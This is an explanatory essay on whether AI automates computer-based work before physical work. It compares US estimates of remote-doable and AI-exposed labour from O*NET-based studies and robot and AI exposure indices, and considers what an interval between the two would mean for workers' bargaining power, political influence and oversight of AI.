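# The order in which automation reaches digital and physical work, and what it means for human leverage

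## What does it mean for automation to reach digital work before physical work?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For much of industrial history, it came first to manual work such as weaving and car assembly. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can produce prose and computer code, have changed that order. Software now does part of the work people do at a computer, while machines that handle objects in ordinary places such as kitchens, hospital wards and building sites lag behind. If the gap lasts, machines will for a time do most computer work while people still do most manual work. The effect on people would depend on how long that period lasts and how much anyone still needs them during it.

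### Tasks, jobs and O*NET

Economists who study automation mostly count tasks. A task is a piece of work with a result, such as filling in a form or fitting a valve, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines seldom take over all of a job's tasks at once. The AI research group Epoch AI describes automation as a steady widening of the set of tasks that machines can do. A worker who loses some tasks to a machine still has her skills and applies them to the tasks that remain, sometimes ones she does less well. Counting whole jobs misses both this gradual widening and the way workers move between tasks.

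Estimates of how many jobs are at risk from automation vary widely with the method used. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) scored whole occupations and put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. In 2016, researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, repeated the exercise but allowed for how much the same job varies between workplaces. Their figure was less than 10% of US jobs, according to the New Statesman, a British magazine. Much of the difference comes from how the studies count jobs that a machine could do only in part.

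Most American estimates are based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 31.0 has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of what people in those occupations do. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), this version was released in August 2026, and 912 occupations have data from job holders and occupational experts. The database rates how important and frequent each task is, as well as the abilities a job requires and the conditions people work in. The scales include examples, such as screwing in a light bulb for the low end of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly into crates for the middle, and performing open-heart surgery for the top.

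O*NET doesn't record whether software could do a task or whether someone could do it from home. Researchers add those judgements by hand or, as Epoch AI did, by using a language model to assess each task description. An estimate built on O*NET is therefore partly survey data and partly judgement about technology. It also describes American jobs, and jobs in other countries may divide up differently.

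### Automation and assistance

A machine automates a task when people no longer have to do it, and assists when a person still does the task but faster or better. Early studies of language models at work mostly measured assistance. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal of their own forecast, cites a study in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot, a code-writing assistant, finished a task 56% faster than a control group. In another study, customer service agents became 14% more productive, and in both cases employers still needed the workers.

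But assistance can turn into automation. The reappraisal gives the example of lamplighters, who carried torches and ladders through the streets to light gas lamps. The first electric street lights each had a switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Then engineers wired the lights to substations, and the job more or less disappeared. The lamplighters' position had already weakened while the technology was only helping, because it let so many other people do the work. Satellite navigation similarly weakened the position of taxi drivers who knew their city by heart. A study Frey worked on found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber entered a city.

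The lamplighters' case also shows a weakness in judging a job's safety by counting the tasks a machine could do. Nobody built a robot that could climb a lamppost, so an analyst checking the old task list would have judged the job safe. Frey and Osborne warn that many economists' estimates make this mistake. The risk of making it is greatest for physical work, where engineers have often succeeded by changing the surroundings. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, navigated with the help of bar-code stickers on the floor.

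### Digital, physical and in-person work

Digital work consists of tasks whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so a person could do them from anywhere. Physical work requires moving through, sensing or handling the material world. In-person work is work people do face to face because someone wants or needs a human present, whether or not it involves handling objects.

Most jobs mix digital, physical and in-person work. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* returns a task list for registered nurses that includes all three. Nurses record patients' medical information, which is digital work once the information exists, and administer medications, which is physical. They also visit patients to check that their care is proper and supervise less-skilled staff, both of which are largely in-person work.

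Some tasks don't fit neatly into one category. The medication task also includes watching for side effects, and a sensor might do some of that long before a machine can help a confused patient swallow a tablet. Handing over the tablet may be in-person work too, if the patient takes it only because she trusts the nurse. The line between in-person and digital work depends on what people will accept. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors saw patients by video, perhaps with some loss of quality. A related term, remote-doable, covers any work a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI counts about a third of US job tasks as remote-doable.

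In-person work needs its own category because better robots would not necessarily replace the people who do it. A more dexterous robot could take over giving injections, but a person will still be needed to sit with a frightened patient for as long as the patient wants one there.

### How the expected order reversed

Early automation mostly took over manual work. William Lee invented a stocking-knitting machine in 1589, but according to Frey and Osborne, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) dates Edmund Cartwright's power loom, which mechanised weaving, to 1785. General Motors introduced the first industrial robot in the 1960s.

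Factories rarely copied what a craftsman did. In one nineteenth-century workshop, two men made a plough in 11 operations, which took 118 hours of labour. A mechanised factory split the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers, used steam power in 72 of those tasks, and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough.

In the 1980s, word processors and spreadsheets also automated some desk work, replacing copy typists and a good deal of repetitive calculation. Typists and assembly-line workers both did routine work, meaning that somebody could write down the rules in advance and have a machine follow them. Economists therefore expected automation to keep replacing routine tasks, whether manual or clerical, but not work that takes judgement.

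In their 2013 forecast, Frey and Osborne extended this picture to machine learning. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine O*NET variables representing three obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, and Frey and Osborne counted any probability above 0.7 as high risk. The table gives some of the results, roughly sorted by the definitions above.

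| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Digital |
| Office clerks | 0.96 | Mostly digital |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | Physical |
| Construction labourers | 0.88 | Physical |
| Electricians | 0.15 | Physical |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | Digital |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | Digital |
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | Mixed |

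These numbers are less certain than they look. The classifier reproduced the researchers' labels well, which shows that their opinions were consistent but not whether they were right. Its scores sometimes contradicted the labels. For example, the researchers had marked waiters as not automatable, but waiters scored 0.94. The scores also concern what technology could do over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and don't estimate how many jobs would be lost.

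Still, the paper implied an order by suggesting that its probabilities could be read as a rough timeline. Transport, logistics, production and much office work would be automated first. Progress would then slow while engineers struggled with perception and dexterity. Jobs that depend on creative and social intelligence would come last. Occupations with higher risk scores tended to have lower wages and education levels, and the paper concluded that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers in the near future.

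The paper's own data hinted at a problem with its assumption that manual dexterity protects a job from automation. High-risk occupations required more dexterity on average than low-risk ones (36 against 22 on the paper's scale), but much less originality (32 against 51). Originality counted for much more than dexterity in the resulting estimates of risk.

Language models then reached the last group while the dexterity problem was still unsolved. In 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that tasks people can do remotely were now potentially automatable, and that the software engineers and journalists they had rated safe were working alongside systems that could code and write. They still thought complex perception and manipulation were hard to automate, in line with Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception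 and mobility of a one-year-old. They also suspected that language models were near the limit of their capabilities, but later models have gone far beyond that level.

The reversal is therefore limited to non-routine work, where writing, programming and analysis moved ahead of cooking and bricklaying in the order of automation. Clerical work and telemarketing were always near the front of that order.

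### The interval

The interval is the period in which machines do most digital work and people still do most physical work. Let *D*(*t*) be the share of digital work that machines do at time *t*, and *P*(*t*) the share of physical work they do, both measured against the mix of work people do today. If "most" means more than half, the interval starts on the date *t*<sub>D</sub> when *D* first passes one half, ends on the date *t*<sub>P</sub> when *P* first does, and lasts *t*<sub>P</sub> − *t*<sub>D</sub>.

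Both dates are thresholds on a gradual process, so neither would bring a sudden, noticeable change. The interval between them depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation reaches half of digital work in 2030 and half of physical work in 2038, an interval of eight years. If legal requirements for a human signature, for example, keep digital automation below 90% until 2045, and physical automation reaches 90% in the same year, then a 90% threshold gives no interval. Measuring work by hours, wages or number of tasks would also change the dates.

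"Do" is also stricter here than "could do". Firms adopt a machine when it is profitable, and Frey and Osborne point to evidence that cotton production at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of machinery. An interval might therefore begin years earlier in one country than in another.

The interval might also be short, or never happen. Software that can do most digital work can presumably do a lot of robot design, which would bring *t*<sub>P</sub> closer. Or robots could spread quickly through warehouses and factories while offices automate more slowly because of liability and habit. In that case *t*<sub>P</sub> would come first, and the formula would give a negative number.

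### Human leverage

Human leverage is people's ability to obtain or prevent things because others depend on them. Here it consists of bargaining power, political influence and oversight capacity. In the interval between the automation of digital and physical work, AI systems, and the firms and governments that run them, still depend on people for physical work but no longer for most digital work. However, they may not depend on any particular person, and a worker whom an employer can replace by tomorrow has little leverage even if the work is essential.

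Bargaining power is the share of the gains from cooperating that a person or group can secure by threatening to withhold its part. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters and actors struck together over generative AI, and film and television production stopped. The strike gave them leverage because the studios had no other source of scripts and performances. Once software can write scripts that studios accept, a writers' strike will disrupt much less production, but a strike by the electricians who light the set would still stop filming. An interval between the automation of digital and physical work would therefore tend to shift bargaining power from digital workers to physical ones, unless so many displaced office workers retrain as electricians that the advantage disappears.

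Political influence rests partly on votes and partly on governments needing people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce orders. Being needed gives people only limited influence. When the Luddites rioted against textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, the British government deployed 12,000 men against them. Frey and Osborne argue that the artisans lost because property owners, who had little to fear from the machines, dominated politics. But the government still needed those 12,000 men to be willing to go. If automation has reached digital work but not physical work, a state could run most of its paperwork on software but would still need people for work like theirs.

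Oversight capacity is the knowledge, time and authority people have to check what AI systems do and to stop them. Checking is mostly digital work, such as reading code, logs and reports. Stopping a system can depend on physical workers, who can cut the power to a data centre or refuse to install the next rack of servers. With digital work automated first, people could keep the physical means to stop a system but gradually lose the ability to tell when they should. If robots had come first, people might instead have given up the physical work and kept their practice at checking.

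## How much work could be automated without robots?

The more of today's work software can do by itself, the more people the interval between digital and physical automation will affect. Researchers have tried to estimate the upper limit of that share for the United States by counting jobs, tasks or working hours. Their estimates range from 13% to more than half, largely because they count different things.

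### Jobs that people could do from home

The best-known estimate comes from a study of remote work, not AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the economists Dingel and Neiman wanted to know how many Americans could keep working through a lockdown. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) sorted nearly 1,000 occupations into those that people could do entirely from home and those they couldn't.

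The study used two O*NET surveys in which workers describe their jobs, with about 25 respondents in the median occupation. Any one of 15 rules could exclude an occupation. Seven concern working conditions. They exclude an occupation if most of its workers are outdoors every day, or if the average worker uses email less than once a month, spends most of the time walking or running, or spends most of it in protective equipment. They also exclude it if the average worker encounters violent people, infections, or minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week. The other eight exclude an occupation if any of these activities is very important to it: general physical activity, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles or equipment, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronics, inspecting equipment or structures, and dealing directly with the public.

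Occupations that pass all 15 rules account for 37% of US jobs and, assuming everyone works the same hours, 46% of US wages. The average job that passes therefore pays about 45% more than the average job that fails.

Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound, because their rules exclude only jobs with clear obstacles to working from home. For example, the rules count 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Reclassifying teachers would cut the total by about six points, to 31%. But the rule about dealing with the public probably excludes too much, since plenty of people do that by phone. It alone rules out occupations with 8.6% of employment, and without it the total would be about 46%. Dingel and Neiman also scored the occupations by hand as a check. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, but the rules had counted childcare workers and ushers as able to work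 from home, and travel agents and telephone operators as unable to.

The share of jobs that people can do from home also rises with a country's income. When Dingel and Neiman applied their US classification to employment data from 85 other countries, the share was more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. Countries with less than a third of US income per person may have only half the US share. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, used a different method for Norway and got a result close to the American one. They paid online raters to judge task descriptions from an international list of occupations, and estimated that 38% of Norwegian jobs could be done from home.

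American job descriptions probably give too high a figure for poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman cite Fernando Saltiel, who surveyed the evidence from workers in ten developing economies and found shares between 5% and 23%. His figure for Ghana was about 5%, compared with 14% using the American classification. *The distributional consequences of social distancing on poverty and labour income inequality* reports that other researchers using the same survey programme also found lower shares than O*NET data give. The ceiling on automation without robots is therefore probably much lower in poor countries than in the United States.

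### Tasks that people could do from home

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that 34% of US job tasks can be done remotely. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every O*NET task, then checked a small random sample by hand and found that the labels looked accurate.

Few occupations consist mainly of tasks that can be done remotely. The three most important tasks can all be done remotely in only 18% of occupations, and the five most important in only 13%. If each important task had an independent 34% chance of being doable remotely, the second figure would be below 0.5%. Remote tasks are therefore concentrated in a minority of occupations, and most of the others have at least one important task that requires someone on site.

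Barnett was surprised that his figures for whole occupations were so far below Dingel and Neiman's 37%. He suggests that the pandemic had temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job remotely, whereas he wanted to know which tasks an AI system with control of a computer might soon take over. The methods also differ. Dingel and Neiman pass an occupation unless something rules it out, while Barnett's stricter count requires five separate tasks to pass. Dingel and Neiman also weight occupations by employment, so millions of teachers count for a lot, while Barnett's 13% is a share of occupation titles.

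The 34% is also a simple count, so a task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that takes most of the day. Barnett later uses the figure as the share of all work in a model of economic output, but a count of task descriptions can't support that use.

### Hours that AI could shorten

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) estimates working time and splits up tasks that combine different kinds of work. O*NET links each task to one or more general activities, and pairing each task with each of its activities turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller units. The paper's standard example is diagnosing and repairing heating systems. It scores the diagnosis as digital work that takes some judgement, and the repair as simpler thinking combined with difficult handwork.

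Each unit gets three scores from 0 to 4 that rate what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time on it by at least half.

The score for cognitive complexity depends on how much an instruction manual would help. C0 work needs no manual, and for C1 work a complete manual is enough. At C2, a manual can give guidelines, but the worker must also use judgement. C3 work needs a specialist, and C4 work produces new methods that other people will follow. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count everything up to C2 as work AI could do.

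The score for physical difficulty depends on what a machine would have to sense, move through or handle. These are the levels, with each one's share of US labour time:

- D0: purely digital work with text, data, code, voice or video (48.9%)
- D1: observing or moving through a place without handling particular objects (14.8%)
- D2: handling objects in a predictable workspace, such as a fixed workstation (16.2%)
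- D3: handling objects in variable surroundings, as in construction or vehicle repair (19.5%)
- D4: sensing, moving and handling all at once, where a five-second pause would cause failure (0.6%)

The regulation score starts at R0, for work that no rule or custom restricts. At R1, customers might object to a machine but no regulator would. R2 covers professional standards and liability, R3 covers laws that reserve an act for licensed people, and R4 covers acts that by definition require a person, such as sworn testimony.

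Three mid-priced language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first scored every unit independently. Each received the same 5,200-word instructions and a profile of the occupation, including its working conditions and licensing status. When they disagreed on a score, they read one another's reasoning and scored again, and the majority score became final. They reached a majority on all three scores for 98.5% of units. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga then weighted each unit by the number of people in the occupation and by an estimate of how long they spend on it. They derived that estimate from O*NET's ratings of frequency, importance and relevance, without timing the work directly.

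Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, since all three models were trained on much of the same text. The scores also varied somewhat between runs. When the researchers scored a sample of 420 tasks three times, pairs of runs agreed on about 89% of physical scores. More capable models from the same companies were more likely to rate tasks D3 or above, so using different models might have made the economy look more physical.

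Purely digital units within AI's reach (C2 or easier) take up 44.7% of US labour time. Excluding those with professional or legal restrictions (R2 or above) lowers the figure to 40.2%, the paper's main result.

The paper also reports that professional standards, laws and the need for a human agent restrict a further 19.6% of labour time. This share includes work at every physical level, such as nursing procedures and commercial driving, so it is not all digital work that AI could do if the rules were relaxed. Among digital tasks within AI's reach, the restrictions account for only 4.5 percentage points, the difference between 44.7% and 40.2%.

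A report from the consulting firm McKinsey's Global Institute, *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar estimate. It classifies about two-thirds of US work hours as nonphysical, and estimates that roughly a third of those hours draw on social and emotional skills that AI mostly lacks. It concludes that software could in theory automate activities that take up 44% of all work hours, and robots another 13%, using technology that has at least been demonstrated in a laboratory.

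### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it measures in the US | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely from home | Jobs | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Pay in those jobs | Wages | 46% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that people could do remotely | Tasks | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose top three tasks are all remote-doable | Occupations | 18% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote-doable | Occupations | 13% |
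| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | All purely digital work | Hours | 48.9% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Digital work within AI's reach | Hours | 44.7% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Digital work within AI's reach and without professional or legal restrictions | Hours | 40.2% |
| Yee and colleagues | Activities that software could take over | Hours | 44% |

These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. Some are shares of jobs, others of tasks, hours or wages, and a share of one is a poor guide to the share of another. Dingel and Neiman, like Barnett, ask whether a person could do the work from home, which requires no assumption about AI, while Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask whether AI could halve the time the work takes.

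The answers can differ widely for one person. Suppose a heating technician works 40 hours a week and has four tasks: diagnosing and repairing faults, installing new systems, testing them, and keeping the records and invoices. In this invented example, she spends ten hours on diagnosis, six on paperwork, and the other 24 on manual work.

Her job almost certainly counts as zero under Dingel and Neiman's rules, because repairing mechanical equipment is very important to it. Only about 1% of jobs in their installation, maintenance and repair group pass. Barnett's classification gives each task a single label. Presumably only the paperwork, one of her four tasks, would count as remote-doable, because nobody can repair a boiler from home. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga separate the diagnosis from the repair and score the diagnosis as digital. Together with the paperwork, that makes 16 of her 40 hours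 digital, or 40%.

The last figure depends heavily on counting the technician's diagnosis as digital work. Software may be able to work out why a boiler has failed, but somebody has to go down to the basement and report what the boiler is doing. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga score diagnosis inconsistently, because they rate a chiropractor's diagnosis of medical conditions as D3, the same level as a physical examination. If they scored the technician's diagnosis that way, her digital share would fall from 40% to 15%.

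### Digital work that software might not take over

The fact that a job can be done remotely doesn't mean that software can replace the worker. One prominent earlier study estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were at risk of being moved abroad. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic point out that most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Moving a job abroad isn't the same as automating it, but the case is a reason not to treat a technical possibility as a forecast.

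Even the 40.2% figure mostly measures work that AI could assist with. A task qualifies if AI could halve the time a worker spends on it, so the other half may still need the worker. If AI halved the time spent on every qualifying task, it would save about 20% of US labour time, and it would save the full 40% only if it completed those tasks without a worker.

The regulation scores rest on the same assumption. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask whether a rule stops a licensed professional from *using* AI. The law allows a doctor to read a scan with software's help because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. It might well be an obstacle if the hospital removed the doctor. The 4.5 points of digital work that rules currently hold back would therefore grow if employers tried to automate tasks outright.

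In-person work is a bigger problem for the estimate. The physical scale measures what a machine would have to do with objects and spaces, and it has no level for being there in person. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried a separate score for physical presence but dropped it, partly because it overlapped with the other scores. As a result, solving problems at a whiteboard counts as purely digital for a maths teacher, as do 19 of a business lecturer's 25 tasks. The 40.2% also includes tasks for which customers would merely prefer a human.

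Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, count classroom teaching as physical work, along with surgery and live courtroom advocacy. They cite evidence that pupils learned less during lockdowns and that school districts with virtual teaching did significantly worse. That evidence is about human teachers on a screen, and a patient AI tutor might do better. But it also suggests that children get something from a classroom besides the lesson. Teachers make up about six points of Dingel and Neiman's 37%, so counting teaching as physical would lower the ceiling by about that much.

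Yee and colleagues exclude work that needs social and emotional skills because they think AI lacks those skills. That reason may not last, since software could become very good at comforting people or negotiating with them. It is hard to tell from an occupation database how many clients would still refuse it, and a much lower price could change their minds.

### Physical work that might not need robots

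Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also exclude digital tasks that need a specialist, although they report that by March 2026 AI models had solved half of a set of very hard mathematics problems, some at the level of early postdoctoral research. Models have improved since then, and the limit at C2 now looks too cautious. Raising it would add little to the total, however, because specialist digital work takes up only about 4% of US labour time.

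Some tasks look physical only because O*NET is out of date. Its lists still have photographers developing film and graphic designers pasting up layouts by hand. They also have paralegals filing documents with court clerks, which the models scored as D3, but many courts now require electronic filing, which eliminates the trip to the courthouse.

Employers can redesign jobs in a similar way. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search nearly 600 million job adverts from five countries for offers of at least one remote day a week. In US occupations that Dingel and Neiman had classed as possible to do from home, an average of 16% of adverts in 2025 offered this. In the occupations they had ruled out, the average was 4%, though the share reached 38% in some. One remote day a week is a much weaker test than working entirely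 from home, and some employers offer remote work without advertising it. Still, the researchers found large differences between firms in the same industry hiring for the same occupation, so whether work can be remote depends partly on how a firm chooses to organise it.

Cameras could extend software's reach further. Including D1 work raises the share within AI's reach and free of professional or legal restrictions from 40.2% to 50.5%. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say this step needs smartphones and wearable devices, not industrial robots. That seems right for watching a gauge or inspecting a damaged wall. But D1 also includes moving around, and their evidence that the technology is ready includes warehouse vehicles and four-legged inspection machines, which are ordinarily called robots. Only part of the extra ten points should therefore count toward the upper limit on automation without robots.

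AI can also make a visit from a skilled worker unnecessary. One of the two researchers photographed plumbing problems at home, showed the pictures to Anthropic's model Claude, and made the repairs without a plumber. The researchers think customers pay a plumber largely for knowing which wrench to turn and where. Once software supplies that knowledge, people without training can do some of the work.

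When a householder does a plumbing repair by following an AI system's instructions, a plumber loses a paid job, but a person still does the physical work, unpaid. This is AI-directed human labour, meaning physical work that people do on instructions from an AI system. It can reduce employment in a trade without automating any of its handwork, and it would look like automation in statistics on paid hours.

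One researcher's experience with plumbing doesn't show how common such substitution could become. The models scored 17 of a plumber's 30 tasks as legally reserved for licensed workers, and many householders would rather not do their own plumbing. But similar substitution could happen inside firms if an employer replaced an experienced technician with a cheaper worker who follows instructions through an earpiece.

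### A range for the United States

Hours are the best unit for estimating the upper limit on how much work could be automated without robots, because measuring in hours includes the digital part of jobs that mix digital and physical work, and gives more weight to tasks that take longer. The 48.9% of US labour time that is purely digital is a reasonable starting point.

A low estimate assumes that AI takes over only the 40.2% of work that is within its reach and free of professional or legal restrictions, and that people insist on human teachers. Teachers hold about 6% of US jobs, so excluding all their hours would lower the figure to roughly 34%. Some people will also want a human for selling, counselling and managing. Subtracting another four points for these, which is a guess, gives about 30%. Dingel and Neiman's estimate without teachers is similar, at 31% of jobs, though it uses a different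 unit.

A high estimate assumes that AI can do all digital work, including specialist work, and that rules and customs no longer prevent its use. It also assumes that cameras and other fixed sensors replace half of the observing and moving about at D1. That would add about seven percentage points to the 48.9%, for a total of roughly 55%.

Some economists give higher estimates. Kording and Marinescu put the virtual part of the economy at 56% to 70%, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, and note that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. But emergency telework included teaching and other work normally done in person, which people did remotely because they had no choice, so it is weak evidence that software could do the same work acceptably in normal times.

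A reasonable estimate is that 30% to 55% of present US working hours could be automated without robots, most likely 40% to 45%. The share of wages would probably be higher, since jobs that people can do from home pay more. Much less work could be automated this way in poor countries.

The interval could begin well before automation reaches this ceiling, because it starts once half of digital work is automated, which is only about a quarter of all US working hours.

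## Do AI and robots affect different jobs?

Language models and robots could threaten the same workers one after the other, or different workers at different times. The difference matters for human leverage, because only the second case leaves one group of workers still needed while another loses ground. Economists study the question with exposure indices, which score how closely a technology's abilities match each job. The indices suggest that AI and robots mostly affect different jobs, though the most direct comparison probably overstates the split.

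### How an exposure index works

To build an index, researchers first list what a technology can do. They score how closely each capability relates to a job's tasks, or to the abilities the job requires. Then they average the scores into one number, weighting each by how much the task or ability matters in the job. A high number means the technology fits the work well. It doesn't show whether employers will adopt the technology, or whether workers will lose their jobs or just get more done.

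The most influential index for language models scores tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built it in 2023 by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge whether a language model could halve the time each O\*NET task takes without lowering its quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe the four classes it used:

- E0: no meaningful saving
- E1: a general-purpose AI system could do it alone
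- E2: it would take extra software or links to the employer's systems
- E3: it would take the ability to interpret images

An E0 task scores 0, an E1 task scores 1, and E2 and E3 tasks score one half. A job's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. Suppose a payroll clerk spends 40% of her time on E1 tasks, 40% on E2 tasks and 20% on E0 tasks. Her exposure is 0.4 + (½ × 0.4) = 0.6. When researchers at Anthropic averaged Eloundou's scores over groups of jobs, computer and mathematical jobs scored 94%, and office and administrative jobs 90%.

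Scoring E2 and E3 at one half is a decision about how much credit to give for software that nobody has built or connected yet, and no data can show that it is the right score. With no credit, the clerk's exposure falls to 0.4, and with full credit it rises to 0.8, though neither her job nor the technology has changed. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks with seven newer models and found that most of the gap between the new labels and the 2023 ones came from tasks of this kind. They also adjusted one version of their index to fit how people use Claude. That version counts fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's if both give half credit, but more if neither gives any. This is probably because the new instructions assume an AI agent that can already browse the web and work in ordinary office software.

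Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans score abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET rates how much each job needs each of 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity, memorisation and written expression. Felten and colleagues took a list of AI applications from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and surveyed people about how strongly each application relates to each ability. A job scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to the applications.

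This method needs far fewer judgements than scoring almost 19,000 tasks, and it works for any technology whose capabilities someone can list. But it describes jobs coarsely. Surgeons and watchmakers both need steady hands and good close vision, and an ability index doesn't record what they use them for.

### An index for robots

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) applied Felten's method to robots. The researchers used Google's Gemini to extract categories from 78 academic, industry and government documents, then condensed the categories into 16 capabilities, including grasping, tool use, moving over ground, planning a route and sensing touch. A small OpenAI model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, taking the viewpoint of a robotics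 engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings for each pair and divided the result by four.

This gives a number *X*<sub>ca</sub> between 0 and 1 for each capability *c* and ability *a*. Adding these up over the 16 capabilities gives the ability's total, *R*<sub>a</sub>. Spatial orientation has the highest total, 11.75. Manual dexterity has 7.00, and written expression has the lowest, 0.31. The raw exposure of job *o* is a weighted average of the totals:

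exposure<sub>o</sub> = Σ<sub>a</sub> *w*<sub>oa</sub> *R*<sub>a</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>a</sub> *w*<sub>oa</sub>, where *w*<sub>oa</sub> = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

O\*NET rates how much an ability matters in a job (importance, from 1 to 5) and how much of it the job requires (level, from 0 to 7).

Suppose a job needs only two abilities. Manual dexterity has an importance of 4 and a level of 4.2, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Written expression has an importance of 2 and a level of 2.1, so its weight is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The job's raw exposure is (0.48 × 7.00 + 0.12 × 0.31) ÷ 0.60, or about 5.7. Swapping the two weights lowers it to about 1.6.

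Finally, the researchers standardise the scores by subtracting the mean for all 774 occupations and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. A job that scores 1 is one standard deviation more exposed than average. Pile-driver operators rank first, and the top 20 also includes sewing machine operators, lorry drivers and airline pilots. The bottom 20 consists of telemarketers, door-to-door sellers and 18 kinds of university and college teacher.

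To compare robots with AI, Sartor and colleagues took a version of Felten's index for language models, kept the 682 occupations that appear in both indices, and averaged the scores within 22 job families. The two rankings of families are almost exactly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the opposite order). The table shows some of the families.

| Job family | Workers in the sample (millions) | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
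|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 9.2 | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 6.1 | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 2.1 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
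| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Management | 10.5 | −0.92 | 1.01 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.2 | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | 1.3 | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | −1.45 | 1.02 |

### How much of the reversal comes from the method?

Some of this reversal comes from how the indices are calculated. Both average over the same kind of O\*NET ability ratings, so more weight on one ability means less on the others. The invented job, for example, could gain weight on dexterity only by losing it on writing. An index that scores dexterity high and writing low will therefore tend to rank jobs in the opposite order from one that does the reverse. Grouping occupations into 22 families probably strengthens the pattern, because averaging hides unusual cases such as pilots.

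The robot scores also depend on how the researchers divided up the capabilities. Spatial orientation probably scores highest because so many of the listed capabilities involve it, including mapping, route planning and two kinds of locomotion. Stamina scores only 2.08, about the same as understanding speech (2.07), which is odd because machines don't get tired.

Sartor and colleagues checked their ratings against those of a second language model. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately on individual pairs (a correlation of 0.81) but almost perfectly on occupations (0.98). Averaging over 52 abilities smooths out many individual errors, so the check shows that the ranking is stable but doesn't show that it is right. A small survey of people also suggested that language models can put pairs in roughly the right order while giving them the wrong scores. The researchers therefore advise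 readers to treat the index as a ranking. A job near the top is more exposed than most, but it could still be very hard to automate.

Task-based measures are a better test because they don't force a job that scores high for one technology to score low for the other. For AI, Sartor and colleagues use an earlier study in which experienced workers judged whether they would accept a language model's output on tasks from their own field. The models completed 52% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs without needing human edits, compared with 12% in construction and extraction. The order of the 22 job families closely matches Felten's, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The percentages are out of date because they pool 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, but the order is evidence that averaging over abilities didn't create Felten's AI ranking.

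*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) ranks jobs in a similar order, after scoring about 19,000 tasks on criteria such as how much training data exists and how much the work relies on knowledge people can't put into words. Management and science jobs score highest, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs score lowest. Schaal designed the index around Moravec's paradox and so partly assumed that physical work would be hard to automate, which makes the result weaker support than it seems.

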